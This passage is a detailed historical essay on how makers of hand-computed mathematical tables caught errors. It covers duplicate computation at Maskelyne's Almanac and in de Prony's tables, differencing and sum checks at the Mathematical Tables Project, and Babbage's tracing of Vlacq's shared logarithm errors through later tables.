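In 1770, Maskelyne's comparer Malachy Hitchens, a vicar in Cornwall, discovered that two computers, Joseph Keech (Croarken spells the name Keach) and Reuben Robbins, had been copying each other's work. Their tables were too similar to have been computed independently. At the error rates above, two honest computers would disagree on about 200 entries in 10,000, so an experienced comparer would find near-perfect agreement suspicious. Maskelyne dismissed both and demanded payment for the extra work they had caused Hitchens.

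Keech and Robbins both lived in London, moved in the same social circle and went to the same coffee house. Croarken explains that Maskelyne later tried to give each month's calculations to two people who lived far apart, which is why his computers were scattered from the north-east of England to Cornwall. Distance made copying slow and inconvenient, but the computers still used the same books and rules.

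Maskelyne's accounts did not always show who was doing the calculations. John Edwards, a clergyman in Ludlow, was officially one of his computers until he died in 1784, when it emerged that his wife Mary had been doing the work all along. Maskelyne kept her on, and she worked on the *Almanac* for more than 40 years. Colonial Williamsburg reports that her daughters later helped, and that after Hitchens died in 1809, Mary temporarily compared six months of each *Almanac* while computing another six.

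### De Prony's two copies

Lardner wrote that two or more "distinct and independent computers" calculated each number in the French tables, and that the overseers judged it correct if the results agreed. He added that de Prony had often seen three or more people, working separately, return the same wrong number. In an 1824 talk, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony said only that his staff did all the calculations twice and that he had prepared rigorous checks in advance.

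The surviving manuscripts support the claim that the work was done twice, but they cast doubt on how independent the two calculations were. De Prony's mathematicians used formulas to calculate a starting value and its differences. They wrote these at the top of a sheet, and a less skilled computer filled in the lines below by addition and subtraction. For the logarithms of numbers above 10,000, the mathematicians supplied a new starting value every 200 entries. One finished copy is now at the Paris Observatory and the other at the Institut de France. Roegel found them nearly identical, apart from the logarithms of numbers up to 10,000. An error in one copy is almost certainly in the other.

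Some of these shared anomalies are too odd for two people to have produced separately. Roegel concludes that when the two versions differed, someone redid one of them until they matched. This gives a correct result only if the overseer knows which version was wrong. Otherwise they may change the correct version to match the wrong one, and the two copies will then look as if they confirm each other independently.

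Something close to this happened in an auxiliary table for the sines of small angles. At 0.00243 of a right angle, the person preparing the Institut copy added 3,525 to 858,338 and wrote 862,863 instead of 861,863. The Observatory copy has the right sum. Somebody noticed the mistake and corrected the Institut copy as far as 0.004, where the third difference should be 1,415,288. But on the next page both copies start from 1,416,288, so the error passed into the Observatory copy, whose own computer had never made it. Twelve pages were calculated from the wrong figure before a new starting value at 0.01 stopped the error. Roegel thinks the computers probably slipped the false calculation past their supervisors, who either checked badly or let it through on purpose.

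Edward Sang, who calculated his own large logarithm tables in the nineteenth century, suspected that de Prony's computers exchanged sheets and corrected them against each other. A computer found out only at the end whether a long run of additions was right, so he had a motive to look at someone else's. Sang had never seen the manuscripts, and Roegel thinks the accusation is exaggerated, though perhaps true in isolated cases. Roegel doubts that computers would have risked their jobs by cheating, or that regular exchanges could have gone unnoticed.

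The logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 10,000 are a better test of duplicate computation, because nobody seems to have reconciled the two copies. The more skilled group calculated these to 19 decimals. Roegel compared both copies with the exact values for the 105 numbers from 9,896 to 10,000. Each copy has 102 wrong values, but the two differ in only 21 values, so comparing them would have flagged only those. Of the 84 values on which they agree, 82 are wrong. Each copy therefore shares about 80 per cent of its errors with the other, compared with 1 in 20 in the example above.

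Most of these errors are only a few units in the nineteenth decimal, and they would not matter if de Prony wanted 12 correct decimals. The error in the logarithm of 1,082 is more serious, because both copies have an 8 in the tenth decimal place where there should be a 7. Two of de Prony's staff, Letellier and Guyétant, compared the tables with those published in 1624 by Henry Briggs, an English pioneer of logarithms, and found that Briggs had a 7. They decided that Briggs was wrong, and de Prony included the 7 in a list of errata for Briggs's book. Francisque Lefort, a French engineer, found the mistake in 1857. De Prony's staff had probably trusted their own figure too much because the two copies agreed.

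Lardner was right that people on the project agreed on wrong numbers, but he was too quick to call them independent. With only two copies, the manuscripts cannot confirm his story of three or more people making the same mistake, but they do show that some of the agreement came from copying or from redoing one version to match the other.

### Why separate people make the same mistake

Two people can also make the same mistake without any contact, most simply by starting from the same wrong figure. In both of de Prony's copies, several of the starting third differences for logarithms of numbers just above 10,000 are wrong by the same amount. Two computers who started from such a figure would get the same wrong column.

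An approximate method can also lead two computers to the same wrong value. De Prony's computers usually rounded each difference before adding it to the next column, and over 200 lines the rounding errors built up. The logarithm of 100,000 is exactly 5, but the additions leading up to it end at 4.99999999999975 in both copies. Neither computer needed to make a slip to reach this number, because the error came from the procedure they both followed.

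Handwriting was another common cause. About twenty people wrote the digits in de Prony's manuscripts, and Roegel found some of them confusing. In the table of sines, someone copied a 9 as a 4 at the top of a page, which spoiled the fourth differences for the next fifty lines. Both copies have the error. Roegel suggests that it happened when someone copied the line onto a new page, and that it would otherwise be very unlikely unless the digit was hard to read.

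De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people with the least education, who worked almost automatically. Someone who knows only how to add has few opportunities to misapply a formula, but is also unlikely to question a wrong starting figure. So these workers were probably no better than the others at catching errors in the figures they were given.

The best-known shared error concerns the star χ (chi) Cephei. Lardner, citing the *Memoirs* of the Astronomical Society, reports that two people separately calculated the Society's star catalogue. William Stratford, who later ran the *Nautical Almanac*, then carefully compared and examined the results. Both calculations gave the same wrong value for the star's right ascension (its east–west position on the sky), and Stratford did not notice the error.

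Francis Baily, an astronomer who was recalculating part of the catalogue, noticed an inconsistency and suspected an error. He worked out the star's position again and got exactly the same wrong answer. When he went over the calculation a second time, he happened to see that he had made the same mistake as the two computers.

In a long catalogue, two people might well go wrong on the same star by chance, but all their figures would rarely agree. It is even less likely that Baily would get the same figures by chance when he picked out that star. Something about the calculation must have made the mistake likely. Lardner does not say what it was, but an easily misread number or an awkward step in the method could have had this effect.

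The earlier arithmetic assumed that every entry was equally likely to go wrong. Suppose instead that 100 of the 10,000 entries are traps that catch half of the people who calculate them, and that the other 9,900 are easy. To keep each person's total at about 100 errors, the easy entries must go wrong about once in 200 times. Two people who never meet will then both go wrong on about 25 entries:

100 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 9,900 × 0.00505 × 0.00505 = 25.25.

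If each trap leads everyone who falls into it to the same wrong answer, about 25 errors go undetected, even though the average error rate is still 1 per cent and neither person has copied anything. Adding a third person would increase the labour by half and reduce the 25 errors to about 12 or 13. Baily was in effect a third person when he first recalculated χ Cephei, and he fell into the trap too.

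### Using a different method

Lardner thought the most effective check on a calculation was to have different people do it separately, and that the check was stronger still if they used different methods. A different method may avoid the step that caused the original mistake. Romanus, for example, used an identity to find the wrong cotangents in the *Opus Palatinum*, where repeating the original division would have given the same wrong values.

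Every 200 entries in de Prony's tables, the last value reached by a long run of additions could be checked against the next starting value, which the mathematicians had calculated from a formula. Both copies gave 4.99999999999975 for the logarithm of 100,000, but the formula gave 5. When the gap was too large, the staff sometimes pasted a strip of paper over the last 10 to 30 lines and filled it in by working backwards from the new starting value. Roegel could not find a fixed rule for when they did this, but they nearly always did it in both copies.

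This check required only one extra value in every 200, and an uncorrected mistake in the differences would usually have affected that value. The check would have missed two errors that cancelled before the end of the run. A note left in the Institut copy warns the printer that the computers checked their results only at every fifth or tenth line, or even less often, and that someone correcting the proofs had already found a pair of cancelling errors in the sines.

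Sang used a second method throughout his own table, which gave the logarithms of the numbers up to 10,000 to 28 places. For each prime number, he found two connections with different sets of other primes, which *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables* describes as computing each logarithm by two independent processes. The prime 101 can illustrate the idea. It is close to 100, and three times 101 is 303, which is close to 304, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 19. This gives two routes to its logarithm:

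log 101 = log 100 + log(101/100) = 2 + 0.0043213738 = 2.0043213738

log 101 = log 304 − log 3 − log(304/303) = 2.4828735836 − 0.4771212547 − 0.0014309551 = 2.0043213738

If the computer's table had a wrong value for the logarithm of 19, only the second result would be wrong. A colleague who repeated the second calculation from the same table would get the same wrong result. But two methods can share an input, and if both had used the logarithm of 19, a wrong value could have affected both results.

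At the error rates used earlier, changing the method could catch more errors than adding another person. If the new method reduced the share of repeated errors from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, one wrong entry would pass instead of five. The second computer would still have to calculate all 10,000 values, and the new method might take longer.

Different methods also make the comparison harder. If two people follow the same rules, they should get the same digits and the comparer can query every difference, but two formulas may leave out different small terms and give slightly different last digits even when nobody has made a mistake. This may have happened in part of de Prony's table of the first 10,000 logarithms, where the two copies disagree on 114 of the 120 values that Roegel examined between 1,163 and 1,401. Roegel suggests that the two groups may have used different formulas. A comparer who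 queried all of these differences would have had to redo almost everything. The practical solution was to calculate more digits than the printed table needed and ignore small differences at the end. Most of de Prony's 19-place logarithms could differ in the last few digits and still agree to the 12 places he may have wanted. The wrong tenth digit in the logarithm of 1,082 would still have stood out if only one of the copies had contained it.

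## Checking by sums and known relations at the Mathematical Tables Project

Gertrude Blanch, the mathematical director of the Mathematical Tables Project, had enough people to compute every value several times, but she did not rely on repeated computation to catch errors. According to the historian David Alan Grier in the Mathematical Association of America's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, she soon learned that people who do the same calculation by the same technique tend to make the same mistakes, so even a third computation would not be enough. She mainly used differencing instead. For the 1941 table of natural logarithms, the Project also tested its values against relations that correct logarithms must satisfy.

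### How Blanch divided the work

Blanch had a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell and had spent 14 years in clerical jobs, ending as an office manager. Most of her staff knew only basic arithmetic. Her assistants searched three New York libraries for usable methods, which were scattered across the literature of astronomy, physics and electrical engineering. Blanch then turned each method into worksheets that broke the calculation into single steps.

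The Project assigned each step to people who could do it. According to NIST, fewer people subtracted than added, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and just one or two did division. The Project had a few second-hand adding machines, which its leaders reserved for calculating starting values and checking results. Machines may have become more common by 1940, when half of the Project's 300 or more people computing worked with paper and pencil, according to the Christian Science Monitor's review of Grier's book on human computers.

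Rankin's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* describes worksheets that let the computers check each other's figures before the floor supervisors, and finally Blanch, reviewed them. According to the NSA, one group calculated and another looked for errors. Ida Rhodes, a mathematician who had also worked as a nurse, helped Blanch with the checking but spent much of the day looking after staff who were ill or disabled. She recalled that she and Blanch started their own work in the evening, after everyone else had left.

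These accounts do not describe the checks on the worksheets. One possibility is a check by totals, which requires only addition. A computer adds up the rows of a sheet, then the columns, and sees whether the two grand totals agree. Mary Clem, who had only a high-school education, developed what she called "zero checks" at Iowa State's statistical laboratory in the early twentieth century. The name suggests a quantity that comes to zero if the arithmetic is right.

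### Relations between entries

The simplest relation between logarithms is ln(AB) = ln A + ln B. The number 54 is 2 × 3 × 3 × 3, so its logarithm should equal ln 2 + 3 ln 3. With the 16-place values in Roegel's reconstruction of the Project's first volume, this gives

0.6931471805599453 + 3 × 1.0986122886681097 = 3.9889840465642744,

which matches the entry for 54 in every digit. A wrong digit in any of the three entries would spoil the match, but the checker would still have to work out which entry was wrong.

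In 1824 Jacob Philip Kulik, who was preparing his own table of natural logarithms, published a list of errors in Isaac Wolfram's table that included the logarithm of 1,658. Archibald (1950) notes in *New information concerning Isaac Wolfram's life and calculations* that this entry was correct. But 1,658 is 2 × 829, and Wolfram's logarithm of 829 was wrong, which apparently nobody reported in print until 1927. Kulik probably noticed that the two entries did not differ by ln 2 and listed the correct one as the error.

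This relation also cannot detect an error that a computer has carried from one entry to others. If someone uses a wrong value of ln 829 to calculate the logarithms of 1,658, 2,487 and 14,922, all three will be wrong by the same amount, but each will still equal the sum of the logarithms of that number's factors. A table built by addition would pass this check whatever values the table-maker had used for the logarithms of the primes.

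To test the logarithm of a prime, the checker needs a relation that connects it to other primes, as in Sang's method. Wolfram already had two of these for 3,343, according to Roegel. The number 23,401 is 7 × 3,343, and its neighbour 23,400 has no prime factor larger than 13. The logarithm of 23,401/23,400 comes from a short series, so

ln 3,343 = ln 23,400 + ln(1 + 1/23,400) − ln 7.

The other relation uses 2,650,999, which is 13 × 61 × 3,343, and its neighbour 2,651,000, which is 11 × 241 × 1,000.

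Some relations are much more sensitive to errors in one entry than in another. For example, a trigonometric table can be checked by testing whether the squares of the sine and cosine of each angle add up to 1. At 1° the sine is only about 0.01745, so an error in the sine changes the sum by 2 × 0.01745 times the size of the error. An error of ten last-place units in the sine would change the sum by about a third of a unit. Rounding the cosine can change the sum by a whole unit, so the check would miss the error in the sine.

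### Values that must end in the right place

When a computer fills in the values between two entries by adding differences, the last addition should reproduce the second entry, as in de Prony's check every 200 lines. If the computer adds a difference to an entry incorrectly, every later entry is wrong by the same amount. An error in the difference itself grows with every line, so an error of one unit made with forty lines left becomes forty units at the end.

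Rounding errors build up in the same way. Over 50 lines, a constant second difference contributes 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 times its own value to the last entry. If the computer has rounded that difference by half a unit, the last entry will be off by more than 600 units even if every addition is correct. The computer therefore has to carry three or four extra digits in the differences.

Checking the end value cannot catch errors that cancel before the end, like the pair in de Prony's sines. It also cannot catch a mistake in copying an entry onto a clean sheet, because the additions do not use the copy.

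### Building the 1941 logarithms

The Project's table of logarithms filled four volumes of about 500 pages each, with every value given to 16 decimal places. National Bureau of Standards (1945) covers the integers up to 50,000 in the first volume, those from 50,000 to 100,000 in the second, and the decimal numbers from 0.0001 to 10, in steps of 0.0001, in the other two.

The staff began with Wolfram's logarithms, which had taken him six years. These covered every integer up to 2,200, then the primes and a few other numbers up to 10,009, all to 48 places. An illness had kept Wolfram from calculating six of the logarithms for the first edition of 1778, so the Project used Georg Vega's 1794 reprint, which included them.

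Nearly nine-tenths of the integers up to 100,000 are composite numbers above 2,200, and the Project found almost all their logarithms by adding the logarithms of their factors. The 8,361 primes above 10,009 needed the formula used earlier for 10,037, which averages the logarithms of the two neighbouring even numbers and adds a small correction.

A smaller prime shows what the correction does, because more of it affects the result. For 53, the neighbours are 52 and 54, and 2 × 53² − 1 is 5,617. Using the Project's printed values:

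| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| ln 52 | 3.9512437185814274 |
| ln 54 | 3.9889840465642744 |
| Average of the two | 3.9701138825728509 |
| First correction, 1/5,617 | 0.0001780309773901 |
| Second correction, 1/(3 × 5,617³) | 0.0000000000018809 |
| Total | 3.9702919135521219 |

The table gives ln 53 as 3.9702919135521218, one unit lower in the last place. The difference comes from rounding, not from the formula. Both neighbours were rounded up, which was enough to change the final digit. The Project avoided this problem by working to 20 places and rounding only at the end.

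The Project calculated the logarithms of some primes from those of other primes it had just calculated. The prime 20,123, for example, is next to 20,122, which is 2 × 10,061, and 10,061 is a prime above Wolfram's range. An error in ln 10,061 would have spread to ln 20,122 and ln 20,123, and to the logarithms of 30,183, 40,244 and every other multiple of 10,061. Since these multiples are more than 10,000 apart, the wrong values would have had correct ones around them, and differencing could have found them.

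The staff differenced the 20-place values, rounded them to 16 places and then differenced them again. Roegel points out that the Project gave no details of these tests, and he expects occasional errors of one unit in the twentieth place. Such an error changes the rounded value only if the last four digits are at the boundary between rounding down and rounding up, which happens for about one value in 10,000. Even if all 100,000 values had been off by one unit, only about ten would have been rounded incorrectly.

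### Sums of ten

The Project derived the last two volumes by subtracting 4 ln 10 from logarithms in the first two. For example, ln 2.0003 is ln 20,003 − 4 ln 10. The sum of ten logarithms of integers should therefore exceed the sum of the ten entries derived from them by 40 ln 10, or about 92.10340372. The Project checked the volumes by comparing these sums.

The table below does this for one group, shortened to eight places. In the last column, someone has made two mistakes in subtracting. They forgot to borrow a 1 at 2.0003 and borrowed one unnecessarily at 2.0004.

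| n | ln n | ln(n/10,000) | ln(n/10,000) with two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 9.90348755 | 0.69314718 | 0.69314718 |
| 20,001 | 9.90353755 | 0.69319718 | 0.69319718 |
| 20,002 | 9.90358755 | 0.69324718 | 0.69324718 |
| 20,003 | 9.90363754 | 0.69329717 | **0.69339717** |
| 20,004 | 9.90368753 | 0.69334716 | **0.69324716** |
| 20,005 | 9.90373752 | 0.69339715 | 0.69339715 |
| 20,006 | 9.90378751 | 0.69344714 | 0.69344714 |
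| 20,007 | 9.90383749 | 0.69349712 | 0.69349712 |
| 20,008 | 9.90388747 | 0.69354710 | 0.69354710 |
| 20,009 | 9.90393745 | 0.69359708 | 0.69359708 |
| Sum | 99.03712516 | 6.93372146 | 6.93372146 |

The first two sums differ by 92.10340370. This is two units less than 40 ln 10 in the eighth decimal place, because rounding 4 ln 10 leaves out about a fifth of a unit in each of the ten subtractions. A checker has to allow for a gap of this size. In the faulty column, one entry is 0.0001 too high and another is 0.0001 too low, so the sum is still correct and the check misses both errors.

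Differencing would find the two mistakes immediately. The first differences in this part of the table should all be about 5,000 units, but around the mistakes they are +14,999, −15,001 and +14,999. But the sums can catch a wrong value of 4 ln 10, which differencing misses, because each sum of ten would be wrong by ten times the error in the constant. The checker would notice this as long as 40 ln 10 wasn't calculated by multiplying the wrong constant by ten.

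Neither set of sums could reveal a mistake in a worksheet value. If ln 20,003 was wrong before the subtraction, ln 2.0003 was wrong by the same amount, and the difference between the sums was still 40 ln 10. To test the values, the Project needed logarithms from another source.

The Project checked its natural logarithms against *Logarithmetica Britannica*, a 20-place table of common (base-10) logarithms that Alexander Thompson had been publishing in parts since 1924. Multiplying a common logarithm by ln 10 gives the natural logarithm. The staff added Thompson's values in groups of ten and multiplied each total by ln 10. The comparison covered 10,000 to 20,000 and 30,000 to 100,000, so they needed about 8,000 long multiplications instead of 80,000. Roegel reports that the comparison found no errors in either table.

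Thompson had not yet published the logarithms of numbers from 20,000 to 30,000, but the comparison still tested the 983 primes in that range indirectly. The Project had to calculate the logarithm of twice a prime from the logarithm of the prime itself, and doubling a prime in that range gives a number between 40,000 and 60,000, where Thompson's values were available. A mistake in adding the logarithms of a composite number's factors would not necessarily have affected any other entry, so the Project had to rely on differencing to check the composite numbers in the range.

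Elsewhere, two errors could have cancelled within a group of ten, as in the example, but they would also have had to escape both rounds of differencing, which is unlikely unless they were very small. NSA says people found few errors, if any, in the Project's publications, although the National Research Council's *Mathematical Tables and other Aids to Computation* (1943) published errata for several of the Project's other tables.

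### The faulty values in Wolfram's table

The Project compared the first 20 places of Wolfram's logarithms with its own values and listed 13 that were wrong. Seven were for primes (829, 1,409, 3,571, 6,343, 7,853, 8,837 and 9,623) and six for composite numbers (1,099, 1,937, 1,938, 2,093, 4,757 and 8,023). Anyone with the table could have found the six composite errors by adding the logarithms of each number's factors, such as 71 and 113 for 8,023.

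Archibald traced who had first found each error, and found that only those at 2,093 and 8,023 were new. Johann Karl Burckhardt had corrected the logarithm of 7,853 in 1817, Kulik had reported the error at 1,099 in 1824, and others had noted the errors at 1,409 in 1865 and 6,343 in 1880. But these corrections were scattered across books and journals in several languages.

The table supports Roegel's view that most or all of the 13 errors were misprints. If Wolfram had miscalculated ln 829, the error would probably have carried over to the logarithm of its double, 1,658, which was correct. Similarly, the logarithm of 1,099 is wrong, but that of its double, 2,198, is not among the known errors. The error at 6,343 also looks like a compositor's, since a later reprint of Vega corrected it by changing one digit, from 1623 to 1633.

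*Recent Mathematical Tables* (1946), which reviewed another reprint of Vega's book, lists at least 31 errors that the reprint shares with Wolfram's original. The Project's list may be shorter because the Project tested only 20 of the 48 places. Four of the additional errors are in the last place of the logarithms of 1,087, 2,173, 2,174 and 2,175. Wolfram probably did carry an error from one of these entries to another, since 2,174 is twice 1,087 and both logarithms are one unit too high. That error is 28 places beyond the last one the Project used.

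### When a sum is better than a second computation

For the last two volumes, adding in groups of ten did not save labour. Repeating all the subtractions would have taken about 100,000 operations. Checking by sums takes nine additions for each set of ten and one subtraction to compare them, or about 190,000 in all. An adding machine that kept a running total would have made the additions quicker, and the staff could reuse the sums of the integer logarithms for the comparison with Thompson.

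Sums are better at catching mistakes that people tend to repeat. At the error rates used earlier, 1,000 of 100,000 subtractions would be wrong, and a second person who repeated 1 in 20 of those errors would leave 50 of them undetected. With sums of ten, a single error in a group always shows. About 43 of the 10,000 groups would contain two or more errors. If each error is a missed or unnecessary borrow, equally likely at any of 20 decimal places, two errors cancel about once in 40 times:

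43 ÷ 40 ≈ 1.

So about one group would pass with two wrong entries in it. The number could be higher if most of the slips happened at the same decimal place, for instance because the borrowing there was awkward. The checker would also have to go through the whole group to find a mistake, since the sum does not show which of the ten entries is wrong.

The comparison with Thompson used another person's table and saved some 72,000 long multiplications. But a sum or identity can replace a second computation only if its two sides do not depend on the same possibly faulty figure. The sums across the Project's own volumes did not meet that condition for errors in the worksheets. Recalculating a logarithm from other primes would have been a better test for those errors.

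Electronic computers can now recalculate the whole table quickly. In 2011 the mathematician Doron Zeilberger published a recalculation of the first volume under the name of his computer, Shalosh B. Ekhad. The calculation took 45 seconds, according to *Table of Natural Logarithms of All Integers from 1 to 50000* (Ekhad, 2011).

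## Comparing a new table with older ones

Thompson's logarithms were a useful test for the Mathematical Tables Project because they came from another source. Earlier table-makers also compared their work with published tables, but those tables often had a common origin.

Comparison took the least work of any check because it needed no arithmetic. At de Prony's rate of 100 values a day, one person would take 1,000 working days to recalculate 100,000 entries. Two people, one reading the entries aloud while the other followed in the second table, could compare them all in about 35 eight-hour days at ten seconds per entry.

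Lardner wrote that people generally assumed a number was correct if two tables agreed on it, because two people computing independently were unlikely to make the same error. But if one table-maker had copied the other, the tables would agree on wrong entries as well as right ones. Comparing them could reveal only the copyist's slips and any corrections made in copying.

### Vlacq's six errors

While Babbage was checking his logarithms for the Irish survey, he noticed that several older tables had the same errors. He looked up the same numbers in other tables and reported six shared errors to the Astronomical Society of London in March 1827. He traced all six to the ten-place table that Adriaan Vlacq published at Gouda, in the Netherlands, in 1628. Roegel (2012) reprints Babbage's paper in *A reconstruction of Charles Babbage's table of logarithms (1827)*.

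| Number | Correct logarithm | Vlacq, 1628 | Correct value to seven places | Vlacq's value to seven places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,626 | 4.3913938751 | 4.3913939751 | 4.3913939 | 4.3913940 |
| 38,962 | 4.5906412420 | 4.5906413420 | 4.5906412 | 4.5906413 |
| 57,628 | 4.7606335475 | 4.7606335875 | 4.7606335 | 4.7606336 |
| 57,629 | 4.7606410836 | 4.7606410436 | 4.7606411 | 4.7606410 |
| 63,747 | 4.8044597512 | 4.8044597412 | 4.8044598 | 4.8044597 |
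| 67,951 | 4.8321958524 | 4.8321958424 | 4.8321959 | 4.8321958 |

Babbage blamed the printer for the first two errors and loose type for the next two. He thought the last two were more likely errors of calculation, especially the one at 67,951. Vlacq's logarithm for the next number is also wrong, apparently because someone added the difference to the faulty value.

According to Lardner, all six errors appeared in thirteen tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 and in six from the Continent: two from Paris and one each from Gouda (Vlacq's original), Avignon, Berlin and Florence. Babbage's list of 22 tables confirms the continental count but not the London one. Three of the 22 (Vlacq's two editions and John Newton's eight-place table of 1658) give more than seven decimal places and contain all six errors. The others are listed below, with the sixth and seventh decimals obtained by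 rounding Vega's ten-place table of 1794.

| Tables | 24,626 | 38,962 | 57,628 | 57,629 | 63,747 | 67,951 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vega (1794, 1820), Babbage | 39 | 12 | 35 | 11 | 98 | 59 |
| Sherwin (five editions, 1726 to 1770), Gardiner (London 1742, Avignon 1770, Florence 1782), Schulze (Berlin 1778), Callet (Paris 1795), Delambre (Paris 1801) | 40 | 13 | 36 | 10 | 97 | 58 |
| Taylor (1792), Hutton (1804, 1811, 1822) | 39 | 12 | 36 | 10 | 97 | 58 |
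| Wingate (1633) | 39 | 13 | 35 | 10 | 97 | 58 |

The first row is correct. Only eight of the thirteen London tables have all six errors. Taylor and Hutton have the first two values right and the other four wrong. Hutton may have followed Taylor, or both may have used the same partly corrected source.

Wingate's figures match Vlacq's with the last three digits cut off and no rounding, which happens to give the right values at 24,626 and 57,628. Cutting off the correct logarithms in the same way would also have produced his last four values, so only the first two are evidence that he used Vlacq's table.

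The Astronomical Society's report of Babbage's paper included a list meant to give the correct seven-place logarithms, but for 24,626 it printed 3913940, the wrong value that Babbage had just pointed out.

### The swapped 8 and 4

The errors at 57,628 and 57,629 are both in the eighth decimal place, where a pressman apparently swapped the 8 and 4 when putting back loose type. Lardner suggested a way to test this explanation. Sheets printed before the accident would have the right digits, so some copies of the 1628 edition should be correct. If the compositor had swapped the digits while setting the page, every copy would probably be wrong.

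The swap made the first entry 400 units too high in the tenth place and the second 400 too low. Taking differences would have revealed the mistake, though adding the two entries would not. The first differences around these entries should be about 75,362, 75,361 and 75,360, but in Vlacq's table they are about 75,762, 74,561 and 75,760.

A seven-place table omits the eighth digit, but the table-maker needs it to round the seventh. The correct logarithm of 57,628 ends in 475 after the seventh place, so the seventh digit stays at 5. With Vlacq's 875, it is rounded up to 6. For 57,629, the correct ending of 836 rounds the seventh digit up from 0 to 1, but Vlacq's 436 leaves it at 0. Lardner counted sixteen seven-place tables affected by the swap. Babbage's list has fifteen with both wrong digits, and the sixteenth is probably Wingate's, which has the wrong digit only at 57,629.

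Rounding also made the mistake much harder to find. In a seven-place table, the two wrong entries produce second differences of +1, −2, +2 and 0, and rounding alone can produce second differences as large as 2. The largest fourth difference is 7, which is above Comrie's working limit of 6 but below 8, the most that rounding alone can produce. A checker might have queried it but could not have been sure anything was wrong.

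Babbage found it remarkable that the last four errors were all in Vlacq's eighth place and all affected the seventh. The way he searched explains much of this, because most of the tables he compared had seven places, and he would usually notice an error in the eighth only if it changed the rounding. An eighth digit that is wrong by 1 does this about one time in ten. Vlacq's table could therefore have had many more eighth-place errors that did not show up in seven-place tables.

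### The Chinese table

The Royal Society had a table of logarithms printed in Chinese characters, with no title page, preface or acknowledgement of a source. Babbage looked up the six numbers and found all of Vlacq's errors. He concluded that the Chinese table was a copy.

Roegel (2012), in *Vlacq's tables in Chinese*, agrees. He thinks Jesuit missionaries produced the table and that it was probably printed in Peking in 1721 or shortly before. The table gives ten decimals and has three columns of 50 values on each page, like Vlacq's. Babbage may have known the answer already, because Vega had written in 1794 that Vlacq's tables had been reprinted in Peking.

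Coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. At the earlier rate of one wrong entry in 100, someone calculating a new ten-place table would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of matching a particular one-digit error of Vlacq's, because each entry has 90 possible one-digit errors. The chance of matching all six would be about 1 in 5 × 10²³.

This assumes that the two people made their errors independently, which is not always true. The swapped digits are better evidence because they probably came from an accident at the press. Someone who recalculated the logarithm of 57,628 would have no particular reason to put an 8 where Vlacq's printer did.

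Roegel also checked the companion table of logarithms of sines. He gives the last two digits of 19 values between 3′ and 57′, and 12 of these are wrong in Vlacq's 1633 table. The Chinese table has the same 12 wrong endings. Any one of them could have come from a similar method, but it is hard to explain all 12 that way.

A shared error does not always identify the immediate source. Vlacq copied a misprint in the logarithm of 80 from Henry Briggs, so a later table with that misprint could descend from either man's table. To tell which, a historian needs an error that first appeared in Vlacq's.

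Shared errors can also contradict what a table-maker says about his sources. In 1658 John Newton scorned Vlacq's "corrupt and imperfect copy" and described a method of calculating logarithms that readers might have thought he had used himself. Sang, in *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms* (1874), compared Newton's table with Vlacq's and found that Newton had copied Vlacq's misprints.

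### Tracing dependence through small errors

Historians can also detect borrowing when one table-maker used another table in a calculation instead of copying its entries. *Editing and Analysing Numerical Tables* (Husson, Montelle and van Dalen, 2021) describes a test for this by Glen Van Brummelen and Kenneth Butler. Van Brummelen applied it to two tables by Shams al-Dīn al-Khalīlī, an astronomical timekeeper in fourteenth-century Syria. They gave the functions

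f(φ, θ) = sin θ / cos φ and g(φ, θ) = sin θ tan φ.

Van Brummelen suspected that al-Khalīlī had saved work by calculating the first table from the second, using the relation

f(φ, 90° − φ ± n) = cos n ± g(φ, n).

The relation is exact, so correct entries in the first table could not show whether al-Khalīlī had used it. Van Brummelen therefore looked at the errors. He worked backwards from each value of f to the value of g that would have produced it. If the result was closer to al-Khalīlī's slightly wrong entry for g than to the correct value, the error in g had probably passed into f.

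He tested eleven columns separately, for values of φ from 5° to 55°. In each, a pattern that strong had less than a 5 per cent chance of appearing if the tables were unconnected. For φ = 5° the chance was 0.2 per cent. In 2000 the historian David King discovered another set of al-Khalīlī's tables, which confirmed that al-Khalīlī had used this method.

The test requires guessing the method, and it works only if each new entry depends on a single borrowed value. A tangent found by dividing a sine by a cosine depends on two borrowed values. Kailyn Pritchard, writing in the same volume, instead tried different combinations of sines and cosines. The fifteenth-century astronomer Regiomontanus gave the tangent of 87° as 1,908,217, on a scale where the tangent of 45° is 100,000. The correct value is 1,908,114. Pritchard got his figure exactly by dividing 59,918 by 3,140, the sine and cosine of 87°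 on a scale of 60,000, rounded to whole numbers. One match could be luck, so she looked for a scale that reproduced many entries.

### Choosing a table for comparison

A table-maker could rule out many older tables in a few minutes by looking up Vlacq's six numbers and checking for his errors, but a table without those errors might still have come from his, as Vega's ten-place table of 1794 did.

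Sang calculated new logarithms to fifteen places and used them to check Vlacq's values for the numbers 20,000 to 30,000. He listed 42 errors: 40 in the last place and two misprints. Vega's table had all 40 last-place errors and one of the misprints, so comparing it with Vlacq's would have revealed only one of the 42. Sang concluded that Vega's compositor had worked from a copy of Vlacq. Vega had corrected many misprints but had never claimed to have recalculated the table.

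Six of the last-place errors were in the logarithms of numbers ending in 0, so Vega could have found them without calculation. The logarithm of 22,200, for example, has the same decimals as that of 2,220, which Vlacq had given correctly earlier in the book.

The best table for comparison came from a separate calculation, preferably by a different method. Sang's table was a good check on Vlacq's because Sang had started again from the logarithms of primes. Vlacq had taken about 30,000 logarithms from Briggs and filled in the other 70,000 using only twelve places, which left many of his last digits unreliable. Someone who repeated that procedure could easily have got some of the same last digits wrong.

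Few independent tables were available. De Prony's remained in manuscript, as did John Thomson's twelve-place logarithms of the numbers up to 120,000. Thomson died in 1855, and *Unpublished Mathematical Tables* (1945) records that his sister gave his table to the Royal Astronomical Society in 1873.

The comparison table also needed more decimal places than the table under test, so that the checker could see how to round the last digit. Vlacq shortened Briggs's logarithms from fourteen places to ten. About 1 in 10,000 of Briggs's values would end in exactly 5000, and the checker could not tell whether the true value was just above or below the halfway point. In 30,000 entries there would be about three such cases, and Vlacq would have got about half of them wrong if he always rounded up. Sang likewise expected only "one or two rare cases" in this part of the table.

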